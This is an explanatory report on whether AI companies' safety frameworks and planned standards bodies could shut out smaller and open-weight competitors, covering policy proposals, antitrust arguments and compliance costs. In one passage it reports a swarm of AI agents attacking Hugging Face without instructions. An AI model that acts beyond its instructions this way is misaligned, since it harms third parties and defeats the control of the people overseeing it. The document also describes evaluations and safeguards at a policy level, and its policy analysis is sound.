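# Could the safety frameworks of leading AI companies become standards that shut out competitors?

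## What safety frameworks are and how they become standards

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company says which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it must do when it finds them. These abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid's computers, could help cause deaths or damage on a very large scale. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in May 2024. These three companies also lead the industry, in that they have the strongest models.

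At first the frameworks bound only the companies that wrote them, and only loosely, since a company can rewrite its own rules. In 2026 they began to turn into more general rules. California and the European Union now expect large developers to have a framework and keep to it, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, an organization that writes common technical rules for an industry. Common rules may well make AI safer. They may also protect the companies that wrote them, because a test or security measure that a very rich company can easily afford can be a serious expense for a small one. This is called entrenchment, a lasting advantage that established firms get from barriers to rivals rather than from better or cheaper products. How likely it is in AI depends partly on what the frameworks contain and partly on how they come to bind other firms.

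### The parts of a framework

The core of a framework is its list of capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need special protection. To find out whether a new model has crossed a threshold, the company runs tests called evaluations. For biological weapons, testers may question the model about laboratory problems that usually only specialists can solve. Or they may have one group of novices plan with the model's help and another with only a search engine, then compare how far each gets.

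If the model has crossed the threshold, or the company cannot rule that out, the framework requires protections. Safeguards keep users from getting at the dangerous ability. The company trains the model to refuse, and runs separate filters that scan the conversation and cut off harmful answers. Security measures protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it up, from theft, because anyone who copies them can run the model without safeguards. A framework also names the people in the company who decide whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead.

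Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version dates from February 2026, is one example. Two of its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make a weapon of a known kind. It crosses the higher one if it can help expert teams make a new kind that could do far more harm than past catastrophes. Another threshold covers sabotage by models that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive systems, and another covers models that could automate the work of large teams of top researchers.

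Anthropic first acted on a biological threshold in May 2025, under an earlier version of its framework, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its testers could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so the company applied the protections. They included filters for weapons-related conversations, rewards for people who found ways around the filters, and a cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, so that stealing the weights would take a long time. The current version adds regular risk reports, in which Anthropic uses its tests and protections to argue how much danger remains. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer are responsible for the decisions, with oversight from the board. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, links to a redacted risk report from August 2026.

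In the third version, Anthropic also gave up its promise not to move on to more dangerous models until the matching protections were ready, whatever other companies did. It argued that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to less careful ones. The policy now lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of others and, separately, a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry, which is already a draft of a common standard.

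OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have much the same structure but use different terms. All three companies cover biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research, but they set different thresholds and test in different ways, so a result under one framework does not carry over to another. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so its commitments depend partly on what other companies do.

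The frameworks' provisions on protecting a model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft fit some competitors badly. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can run or change the model, and a duty to guard them from theft would in effect forbid that. The leading companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret, so they would lose nothing by such a rule.

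### How a company's rule comes to bind others

A safety framework can start to become a standard once it is published, because outsiders can then compare the company's conduct with its promises and rivals can copy the text. Anthropic counts on this copying. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way it happens. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and adds that it works better for a company that is in the lead.

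Companies also imitate one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. The Forum publishes reports on how its members test for dangerous abilities and set thresholds, and the members exchange information about threats. It cannot compel anyone, but it can turn the habits of a handful of companies into "industry practice". Governments have also encouraged the spread of frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including smaller developers such as Cohere of Canada and Mistral of France, promised to publish them.

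A practice with that standing can then enter the law by reference. Since January 2026 a California statute, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain how they take account of national and international standards and of best practices the industry agrees on. The legislature wrote no tests, so the industry's documents will serve that purpose, at least until somebody else writes better ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to a framework, and in return they get an accepted way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Both regimes exempt developers below certain numerical thresholds.

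Customers could also make a common standard binding through contracts, without any legislation. If a bank, an insurer or a government department required every AI supplier to be audited against the standard, even a developer that no law covers would need the audit to win the contract.

None of this creates a body to judge whether developers' safety rules are strong enough. California can punish developers for breaking the safety rules they publish, but those rules may be weak. A standards body could solve this problem if it had the power to test models, approve auditors or keep a product off the market, and most of the debate in 2026 was about creating such a body.

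### The proposals of 2026

The year's policy papers came out while the White House was changing its position on advanced AI. President Trump called off a May 21 signing ceremony for an executive order on the subject because he disliked the text, then signed a later version without ceremony at the start of June (Fortune, 2026). On June 2, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading of the blueprint, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was meeting congressional leaders that week.

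Anthropic went further on June 10. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* complains that AI moves at a different speed from the institutions meant to govern it. Amodei wanted to give the government legal power to block dangerous releases and to make testing mandatory, whereas the executive order had left it voluntary. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) immediately predicted that critics would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

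Google's contribution followed on July 14 and has shaped the debate more than the others. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. It regulates US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI body would also have federal oversight. The industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

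The body picks a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and sets a threshold score. A model that reaches the score is "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights are open or closed, and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab". At first, these labs would voluntarily hand over new models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous abilities, in areas such as cyberattack and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the procedure had been shown to work, passing it would be required to sell in the US market. Models below the score, "say from startups or academia", would be exempt.

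How long a smaller developer stays exempt depends on how the threshold score changes. Hassabis would update the benchmarks regularly to keep pace with the field. If the threshold rises with the best models, a company that trails them by a year stays exempt indefinitely. But a model that could help with a biological weapon is still dangerous after a stronger one appears. If the threshold were based on that danger, it would stay fixed, and many more developers would cross it in time. The proposal allows either reading. Hassabis also expected the labs to advise on the first tests until the body could write its own in secret, so the leading labs would have the most influence while the rules were taking shape.

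Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the plan, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), which compared the leaders' proposals. Amodei favored a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that would have the power, from its first day, to stop a release. Altman preferred an international forum under US leadership, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would use access to advanced models and markets as leverage. All of them wanted outside testing and some body able to limit access to dangerous systems. The US government had by then restricted or delayed access to new models twice that summer, once Anthropic's and once OpenAI's, and that alone may have made a predictable procedure look attractive.

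Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be working within months, ideally "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). For a while that seemed possible. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite a July 17 Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing.

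The plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new executive order, separate from the one Trump had signed in June, was drafted but did not find enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, names the opponents as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had both spoken publicly against it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Both accounts draw on anonymous sources who spoke to the news site The Information. If these accounts are right, the companies turned to a private body only after failing to get a public one, which makes it less likely that they had wanted to escape supervision all along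 but does not show how the private body will affect competitors.

On September 12, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was alarmed by AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with employee-level access, and committed Anthropic to this at once (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

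The companies' discussions began before the essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15. Between the essay and that confirmation, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

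### The plan for SAFA

On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the planned body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. In early December 2026, it was still a plan.

李 gives the most detailed description of SAFA's tasks. SAFA would support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and set up a system for qualifying independent auditors. It would also specify how the labs should carry out the safety commitments they have already made voluntarily. Safety frameworks consist largely of such commitments, so in doing this SAFA would turn the leaders' own promises into a common text with a common interpretation.

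SAFA would write the benchmarks that decide which models need an assessment. The first round is not expected to cover Meta or many open-source developers, though they could be included later if their models reach the threshold. The costs would therefore fall mainly on the companies that designed the scheme at first, which counts against the suspicion that the leaders are inventing a burden for everybody else. But the scheme could still disadvantage competitors over time, since firms left out at the start may have no say in the rules that later apply to them. Some people in the industry already fear a new barrier to entry, particularly for open-weight developers, who might find it hard to take part in writing the standards.

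The working group had not decided who can join SAFA or whether SAFA should run its own tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing. Some in the group think the center has too few resources for the job, but nobody has decided how it and SAFA would divide the work. Possible leaders under discussion included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, but the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

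The largest gap is enforcement, for which, as Stan notes, the companies have set out no plans. In Hassabis's July proposal, a federal supervisor would back the body, and a model that failed would eventually lose access to the American market. SAFA as reported has neither feature. Without them, it can publish standards and perhaps expel a member, but it can shut out a competitor only with outside help, for example if a legislature adopts its standard or large customers insist on its certificate. SAFA may also be just a response to public worry. A person who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes found a new organization for that reason.

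Five days after that report, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general). Six American companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord contains four voluntary steps. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) mentions strong internal controls, an independent external auditor who checks whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company that reviews the auditors' reports. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed on protections against unintended access to systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

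Trump described the accord as "morally binding", meaning that nobody can sue over it. "They're going to be policing each other," he told reporters, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Still, the signers wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into laws and regulations over time. Meta and Nvidia also signed, although their chiefs had reportedly helped to stop the executive order. They seem to have objected to a regulator, since they agreed to audits. In his November essay, Amodei cites the accord as support for steps like his embedded evaluators, then outlines federal legislation with mandatory audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

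### Shutting rivals out, or agreeing to compete less

People in this debate often confuse two harms, exclusion and collusion. Exclusion means that established firms keep rivals out of a market or hold them back. Collusion means that competitors agree to compete less, for instance by fixing prices or delaying new products. Safety standards would most plausibly exclude competitors by raising rivals' costs, a strategy in which a firm profits by making its competitors' production more expensive, even if it bears some cost itself.

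A quick way to tell collusion from exclusion is to ask whether the agreement helps or hurts a firm outside it. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colluded to release new models half as often, Cohere would benefit because it would have more time to catch up. If they instead agreed on an expensive set of tests, and the government then barred untested models from sale, Cohere would be at risk of exclusion because it would have to pay for the tests before it could sell anything. The rule would add little to the leaders' costs, since they already run many such tests. Customers may lose in both cases.

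Gomez's word "cartel" blurs the difference between collusion and exclusion. A cartel usually means collusion, which outsiders can profit from. In his blog post, however, he complained about who writes the guardrails, who gets to take part and whose interests the rules protect. Those are complaints about exclusion, and much of the evidence about slowdowns and pauses is irrelevant to them.

Most legal writing on cooperation between AI labs has focused on the risk that antitrust law discourages useful cooperation, rather than the risk that cooperation shuts out competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from joint testing and information sharing even when these are clearly beneficial. An essay on the legal site Lawfare argues that the conflict with antitrust law is sharpest for a coordinated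 pause, in which a company openly says it would stop developing its most lucrative products if its competitors verifiably did the same. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support. In September, chatbot subscribers sued the leading companies over their public backing for a slowdown.

The same document can raise problems of both exclusion and collusion. The body Hassabis proposes could refuse a model entry to the US market, and it could also coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs. Amodei puts common standards and speed limits into a single step of his plan. The two are also linked in practice. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", probably meaning that no careful lab would lose ground to a careless one. But if the leaders slow down and the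 firms behind them do not, the leaders' advantage shrinks, which gives them a motive to want those firms bound by the same rules. They would also have a legitimate safety reason, since a dangerous model could do the same harm whichever firm released it.

The remedies conflict, because including more companies in writing the standard makes it fairer to outsiders but also makes it easier for a whole industry to agree to slow down.

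## The case that the frameworks will entrench the leaders

The most direct objection to the leaders' plans has come from a competitor, Cohere. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, posted on September 13, 2026, Aidan Gomez objects to a few dominant Silicon Valley companies defining safety for the whole world and setting the speed of progress while they ask governments to bend competition rules for them. He agrees that AI needs guardrails and says he does not play down the risks. Cohere's systems run inside banks, telecom networks and defense ministries, where a failure can hurt people who never used the systems.

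Other critics have supplied further parts of the argument. Put together, it has five steps:

1. The leaders know most about the risks of AI, so they write the tests.
2. They choose tests and safeguards that fit what they already do.
3. Complying costs every developer roughly the same amount, which hurts most where revenue is smallest.
4. Developers of open-weight models cannot provide some of the safeguards at any price.
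5. A law then adopts the standard and makes the leaders' advantage permanent.

The evidence for some of these claims is much better than for others.

### Who writes the tests

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that AI models are so complex that legislators have to rely on the industry's expertise when they write rules, and that companies can use that reliance to shape the rules in their own favor. They might, for instance, get the legal categories of developer and user defined so that most of the compliance cost falls on others. Large companies have also already paid for their lobbyists and contacts, while the people who would have founded a competitor in two years' time have no lobbyists.

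AI companies also help shape the tests themselves. Abdu and Jacobs point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that evaluations appeal to policymakers because they look like neutral measurements, although the companies that create AI also do much of the design and marketing of these evaluations. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, says that industry set or helped to set many of the validation standards at the British and American government institutes for AI safety. Its example is Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers but is not one of the leaders, so the example shows the influence of the wider industry. But Hassabis himself expects the leading labs to advise on the first tests of his proposed body.

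It is harder to show that the leaders would pick tests they already pass. A test for dangerous abilities is a poor way to favor the leaders, because the strongest models are the most likely to turn out dangerous. The leaders' advantage would come from the safeguards required after a bad result. A leading company has already built its filters, hired its testers and secured the computers that hold its weights. If a standard prescribes those particular measures, rather than a level of safety that developers could reach in other ways, every competitor has to pay for measures the leader already has in place.

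That is mostly inference so far, since SAFA has no published standard to compare with its founders' practices. A dispute over a Massachusetts safety bill gives a small hint. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports on the findings, and penalties for noncompliance. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version with none of these. Anthropic's policy already provides for regular risk reports, so a suspicious reader could say that each company backed the version that would require it to change least. But the episode suggests that the leaders have no agreed list of safeguards to impose on everyone else.

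### The same bill for a smaller firm

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose an audit, and the staff to prepare for it, cost $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 percent of it, and one with revenue of $200 million would spend 10 percent. (These figures are invented, and real costs may be far lower.) R Street argues that rules of this kind let established firms charge higher prices or gain market share, because their rivals' costs have risen by more than their own.

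Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt (2026) applies the point to Amodei's demand for mandatory testing before release. He accepts that safety testing is important and that there are legitimate reasons to require it. But he warns that a legal requirement can quickly become a costly box-ticking exercise that smaller firms cannot afford, which would leave customers with only a few providers.

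Neither Masnick nor R Street gives figures for any of this. Masnick also passes over the exemption for less capable models in Amodei's proposal. In his reply to the critics, which Anthropic published on July 27, Amodei praises plans that would exempt such models entirely, as Hassabis's would. An exempt developer pays nothing, so the cost argument applies only to developers whose models are capable enough to cross the threshold but who earn far less than the leaders. There may be only a handful of these companies, but they are the ones most able to take customers from the leaders.

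### Safeguards that open-weight developers cannot provide

In July 2026 one such company, the Chinese startup Moonshot, alarmed officials in Washington. It had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Officials talked about sanctions, and companies began to fear a ban. An open letter dated July 24 urged the government not to restrict open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

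Both sides agree on the technical facts. Amodei writes that it is very hard to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. The developer of a closed model can do all three because every request passes through its own servers, where it can filter an answer or close an account. An open-weight developer has no such control over copies running on other people's computers. If a standard requires monitoring or the ability to shut off access, that developer cannot comply, however much money it has.

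The charge of regulatory capture, that an industry steers its own regulation to its advantage, comes up most often here. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration and formerly its AI czar, say that safety scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release anything. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, had said much the same to a senator in November 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that used its model. Fortune (2025) reports that he wrote, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," and warned of open-source models "regulated out of existence".

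Startups that only use open models would suffer too. Harry Godfrey, who directs an association of nearly 200 of them called the Little Tech Association, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Godfrey was talking about an outright ban, which Amodei also opposes. A testing rule would do less damage unless open models could never pass the tests.

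Whether open-weight developers could comply depends on the rule's wording. If the rule is that a model must not help a novice make a biological weapon, an open-weight developer may be able to comply by removing that knowledge before release. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable parts, which he thinks may make open models safer. If the rule is instead that a developer must monitor its users, such research will not help.

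The two sides also disagree about how much excluding open models would improve safety. The signatories of the open letter point out that closed models can also "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that anyone can inspect an open model and help repair it. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Amodei thinks biology is different because someone with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years to produce and distribute. He wants testing to settle the matter, which seems reasonable, although it makes the choice of tests even more important to open-weight developers.

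### How the law could make it last

Gomez supports the last part of the argument with two historical cases. In the first, the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings in 1975 for its rules on how much capital financial firms must hold. It officially designated three rating agencies and never published criteria for others to qualify. The bond issuers paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later, Gomez writes, there were still only three agencies, and they went on to give their top grade to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

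His other case is a 1985 European exemption that freed car manufacturers from parts of competition law. The manufacturers had argued that they needed to control who was qualified to sell and service modern cars because the cars were complex and safety-critical.

In both cases, a safety or quality argument became a lasting legal barrier, but neither case quite shows what Gomez needs to show. The 1975 designation protected the agencies from other rating agencies, but anyone could still issue a bond. The car exemption gave manufacturers power over dealers and repair shops, but did not keep rival manufacturers out of the market. In AI, the closest parallel to the rating agencies would be the auditors that SAFA plans to qualify. If SAFA approved three auditors without saying how a fourth could apply, the developers who had to hire them might face high prices and long waits. That could hold smaller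 developers back, but less directly than if SAFA rejected their models.

The comparison is also weaker where the criteria are public. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules state their thresholds, so a developer can at least see what it would have to do. Nobody outside the working group knows yet what SAFA would require.

R Street goes further than Gomez and warns that companies can use state power "to regulate the competition out of existence". SAFA currently has no such power. Other critics worry that the companies want an exemption from antitrust law. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, the anti-monopoly writers Hanley and Rao (2026) treat this request as a ruse. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, speaks of a "cartel-like policy" in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

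### The argument from commercial motive

Much of the suspicion comes from timing. Stokel-Walker notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (November 17, 2026) that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models cut into their commercial lead.

R Street had already argued that strong competition may lead AI companies to seek protection from the state. Leadership in AI had passed back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices had fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. This helps customers but hurts companies that have to keep spending to stay ahead.

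Masnick thinks the details of Amodei's July proposals reveal the motive. Amodei wants mandatory tests and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He and American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. Masnick argues that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, a rule against distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors.

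This argument is clever, but it leaves out Amodei's main reason for supporting the crackdown, which is that distillation helps an authoritarian government catch up with the United States in military AI. A safety test before public release would do nothing about a model that an army keeps to itself. One can doubt Amodei's reason, but it is not the one Masnick refutes. Masnick is right that the crackdown would also protect Anthropic's sales. Amodei admits that a ban on Chinese models would shield American companies from competition, but adds that "that has never been my goal".

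Competition from cheap Chinese models also cannot explain why the companies began to warn of danger, because the warnings came first. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, sixteen months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which R Street cites as a sign of new competition. Amodei asked for mandatory testing in June 2026, before the alarm over Kimi K3. Chinese competition may explain why the companies now push some proposals harder than others.

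The critics also have commercial interests. Cohere, which signed the open-weights letter (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*), competes with the companies Gomez accuses. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the campaign for the letter, sells chips to almost everyone and gains when more companies train and run models. Most of the arguments in this debate come from parties with a commercial interest, which is not enough to discredit them.

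### Bootleggers and Baptists

The entrenchment argument can hold even if no one is lying. R Street makes this point with economist Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory. Baptists in the American South wanted the law to close liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave the law a respectable justification. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, had a financial interest in the same law because it closed their competitors for a day.

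In R Street's version, the Baptists are AI safety campaigners, many of whom it calls "undoubtedly sincere", and the bootleggers are the established companies. It adds that people in an industry may honestly share the campaigners' fears. Even then, the resulting rules can cost smaller firms more than large ones, just as they could if the industry had lobbied only for an advantage.

In AI, the people who sincerely want safety rules (the "Baptists") are often the same people who stand to profit from them (the "bootleggers"). In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). At least some of them are probably sincere. But an engineer at one of these labs who tries in good faith to write a common standard will probably describe the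 safeguards she knows, which are the ones her employer uses. She may never have worked at a firm that could not afford them. The standard may then favor her employer even though she never thought about competition.

The critics draw different conclusions. R Street prefers private governance, with several competing providers of rules, and thinks public regulation crowds it out. AI Now complains that safety efforts have been too voluntary and too industry-led. Gomez is attacking a private body that the leaders would run. R Street might tolerate SAFA if other bodies could compete with it, while AI Now would probably see it as more of the same problem.

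### Why motive does not show effect

A company can want protection from competitors and fail to get it. The threshold might exempt most of its rivals, they might find a cheap way to comply, or the leaders might not agree on what to ask for. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that a cartel will form, since Zuckerberg wants no part of one and technology executives are used to competing ruthlessly. This argument addresses collusion better than exclusion, because three companies could write a standard that hurts outsiders while still competing with one another for customers. But it does show that the companies' wishes are a poor guide to what will happen.

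The leaders' sincerity doesn't settle the question either, as the example of the engineer shows. Their motives mainly help us decide how far to trust them when there is little evidence, for instance when they say a safeguard is indispensable and no outsider can check.

Most of the five claims can be tested against evidence, without any theory of motive. Drafting records and membership lists would show who wrote a standard. Once SAFA publishes a standard, anyone can compare it with the frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and check whether it accepts other ways of reaching the same level of safety. Accountants can measure the cost of compliance as a share of revenue at the firms the rules cover. The wording of a rule will often show whether compliance is possible for open-weight models.

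It is harder to establish whether any of this entrenches the leaders. If it does, fewer companies should stay close to the best models after the rules take effect, and prices should fall more slowly. But both could also happen because training a top model keeps getting more expensive. A better test would compare developers just above a threshold with similar ones just below it, or look for companies that hold back a good model to avoid crossing the threshold. The claim that a legal advantage will become permanent will take the longest to check, because the AI rules are at most a few years old. For now, the only evidence on that claim comes from industries whose standards are decades old.

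## The case for common safety standards, and who should write them

Supporters of common standards begin by noting that most of the people a dangerous model could hurt neither built it nor bought it. A company that releases a model with weak safeguards keeps the revenue, but if someone uses the model to make a virus, strangers bear most of the harm. Economists call harm that a transaction does to outsiders an externality, and it is one of the oldest reasons for regulating a market.

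### Why competition can reward carelessness

Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and that three more months of testing would remove the risk but cost the developer $200 million in lost sales. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the world would gain from the delay. But a developer worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million, which is less than the delay would cost it.

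Lawsuits cannot close this gap, because the company would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) expects AI companies to discount the threat of lawsuits for this reason. He doubts that insurance would do much better. For nuclear power, the whole pool of private insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft, and the government has to provide a further tier of cover.

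The gap is wider for small companies. A developer worth $1 billion would count only $1 million of the same expected damage. So the argument for a common minimum applies at least as strongly to a small company with a dangerous model as to Google, which weakens the case for exempting developers by revenue alone.

Competition also pushes companies to do less safety work. In Thomas's account, a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may then lose the investors it needs to fund its next model. He cites Anthropic's retreat from its promise to hold back dangerous models, and says that OpenAI cut the time it spends on safety testing before release. Hassabis similarly complains that in the commercial and geopolitical race, "advances on the frontier are outpacing our understanding of the technology". If every developer had to test for three months, a careful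 company would not lose customers to a hastier one.

Some of the companies' critics accept this part of the argument. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that an unrestrained AI race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But he asks why Amodei should have a say in the pace when Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

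The evidence that competition forces companies to be careless is weaker than Thomas suggests. He writes that Anthropic had "no choice" but to drop its promise. That is the company's own explanation, and a company that wanted to move faster anyway would also blame its competitors. Anthropic has since delayed some of its work unilaterally, though no law required it to. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and that it now waits 14 days before letting a new model help improve future ones. These delays show that a company can be cautious under competition, at least when it is in front.

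But one company's caution is not enough to keep the public safe. Amodei himself warns, in the essay that Stanton reports on, that "the defection of one company" would be enough to put people at risk. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) made the same point about voluntary codes, which nobody can enforce and which are only as good as their least careful participant.

### How a standard could spare smaller developers

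Supporters say the weakest-link argument still allows exemptions for models too weak to do great harm. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a policy paper from June, would start by covering models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. It calls this number a placeholder, since computation is a poor guide to danger. A better test would be whether the model can meaningfully help with a cyberattack or give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

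Google's threshold would depend on the danger itself, whereas Hassabis's plan, which came a month later, would use benchmarks that the standards body regularly updates to keep pace with AI's progress. Google's threshold is the right one for safety, but it would exempt fewer companies every year as training gets cheaper.

OpenAI's June blueprint promises to reduce risk without "locking today's industry structure into law". Khan replies that this protection is "asserted rather than engineered". The audits and tests would still impose a cost on startups just as they try to join the leaders, and the blueprint doesn't specify when the requirements would begin to apply or who would pay for them. Google and Thomas both want the industry to fund the regulator, but they also don't explain how large and small members would split the cost.

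A common test could also save smaller developers money. Khan notes that the companies' voluntary commitments, the EU's code, the state laws and the federal testing center do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. If one thorough $8 million test replaced five incompatible tests that cost $4 million each, every developer would save $12 million. A leader would hardly notice the saving, but it would matter to a small company. Google would go further and seek agreements under which other governments automatically accept a model that the American body has verified. A certificate that everyone recognizes might also help an unknown developer sell to a bank that has so far bought only from well-known companies.

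All this depends on the common test replacing the others. If California and Brussels keep theirs, companies will face a sixth test. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposes this unless the federal law is at least as strict as its own proposal. None of the companies' papers includes an estimate of the saving. Axios compared the leading companies' proposals in July and expected certification to favor OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because they already employ the necessary lawyers, security teams and technical staff. It expected startups and open-source developers to face "a much steeper climb".

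### What the companies know that regulators do not

The companies' main reason for helping to write the rules is that they understand the technology best. Thomas explains that a regulator would struggle to catch up because much of what it needs to know about training methods and test results is secret, and some of it is unwritten knowledge held by the companies' staff. Government pay scales make it hard to hire these people. By the time a legislature had agreed on detailed rules, they would describe models that nobody used any more.

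Google thinks an industry-funded body could pay market salaries, get its staff security clearances and revise its tests quickly. FINRA shows that quick revision is possible. It can put minor rule changes into effect at once, and the Securities and Exchange Commission then has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas adds that even the EU, which has the most ambitious AI law, leaves its technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of industry participants.

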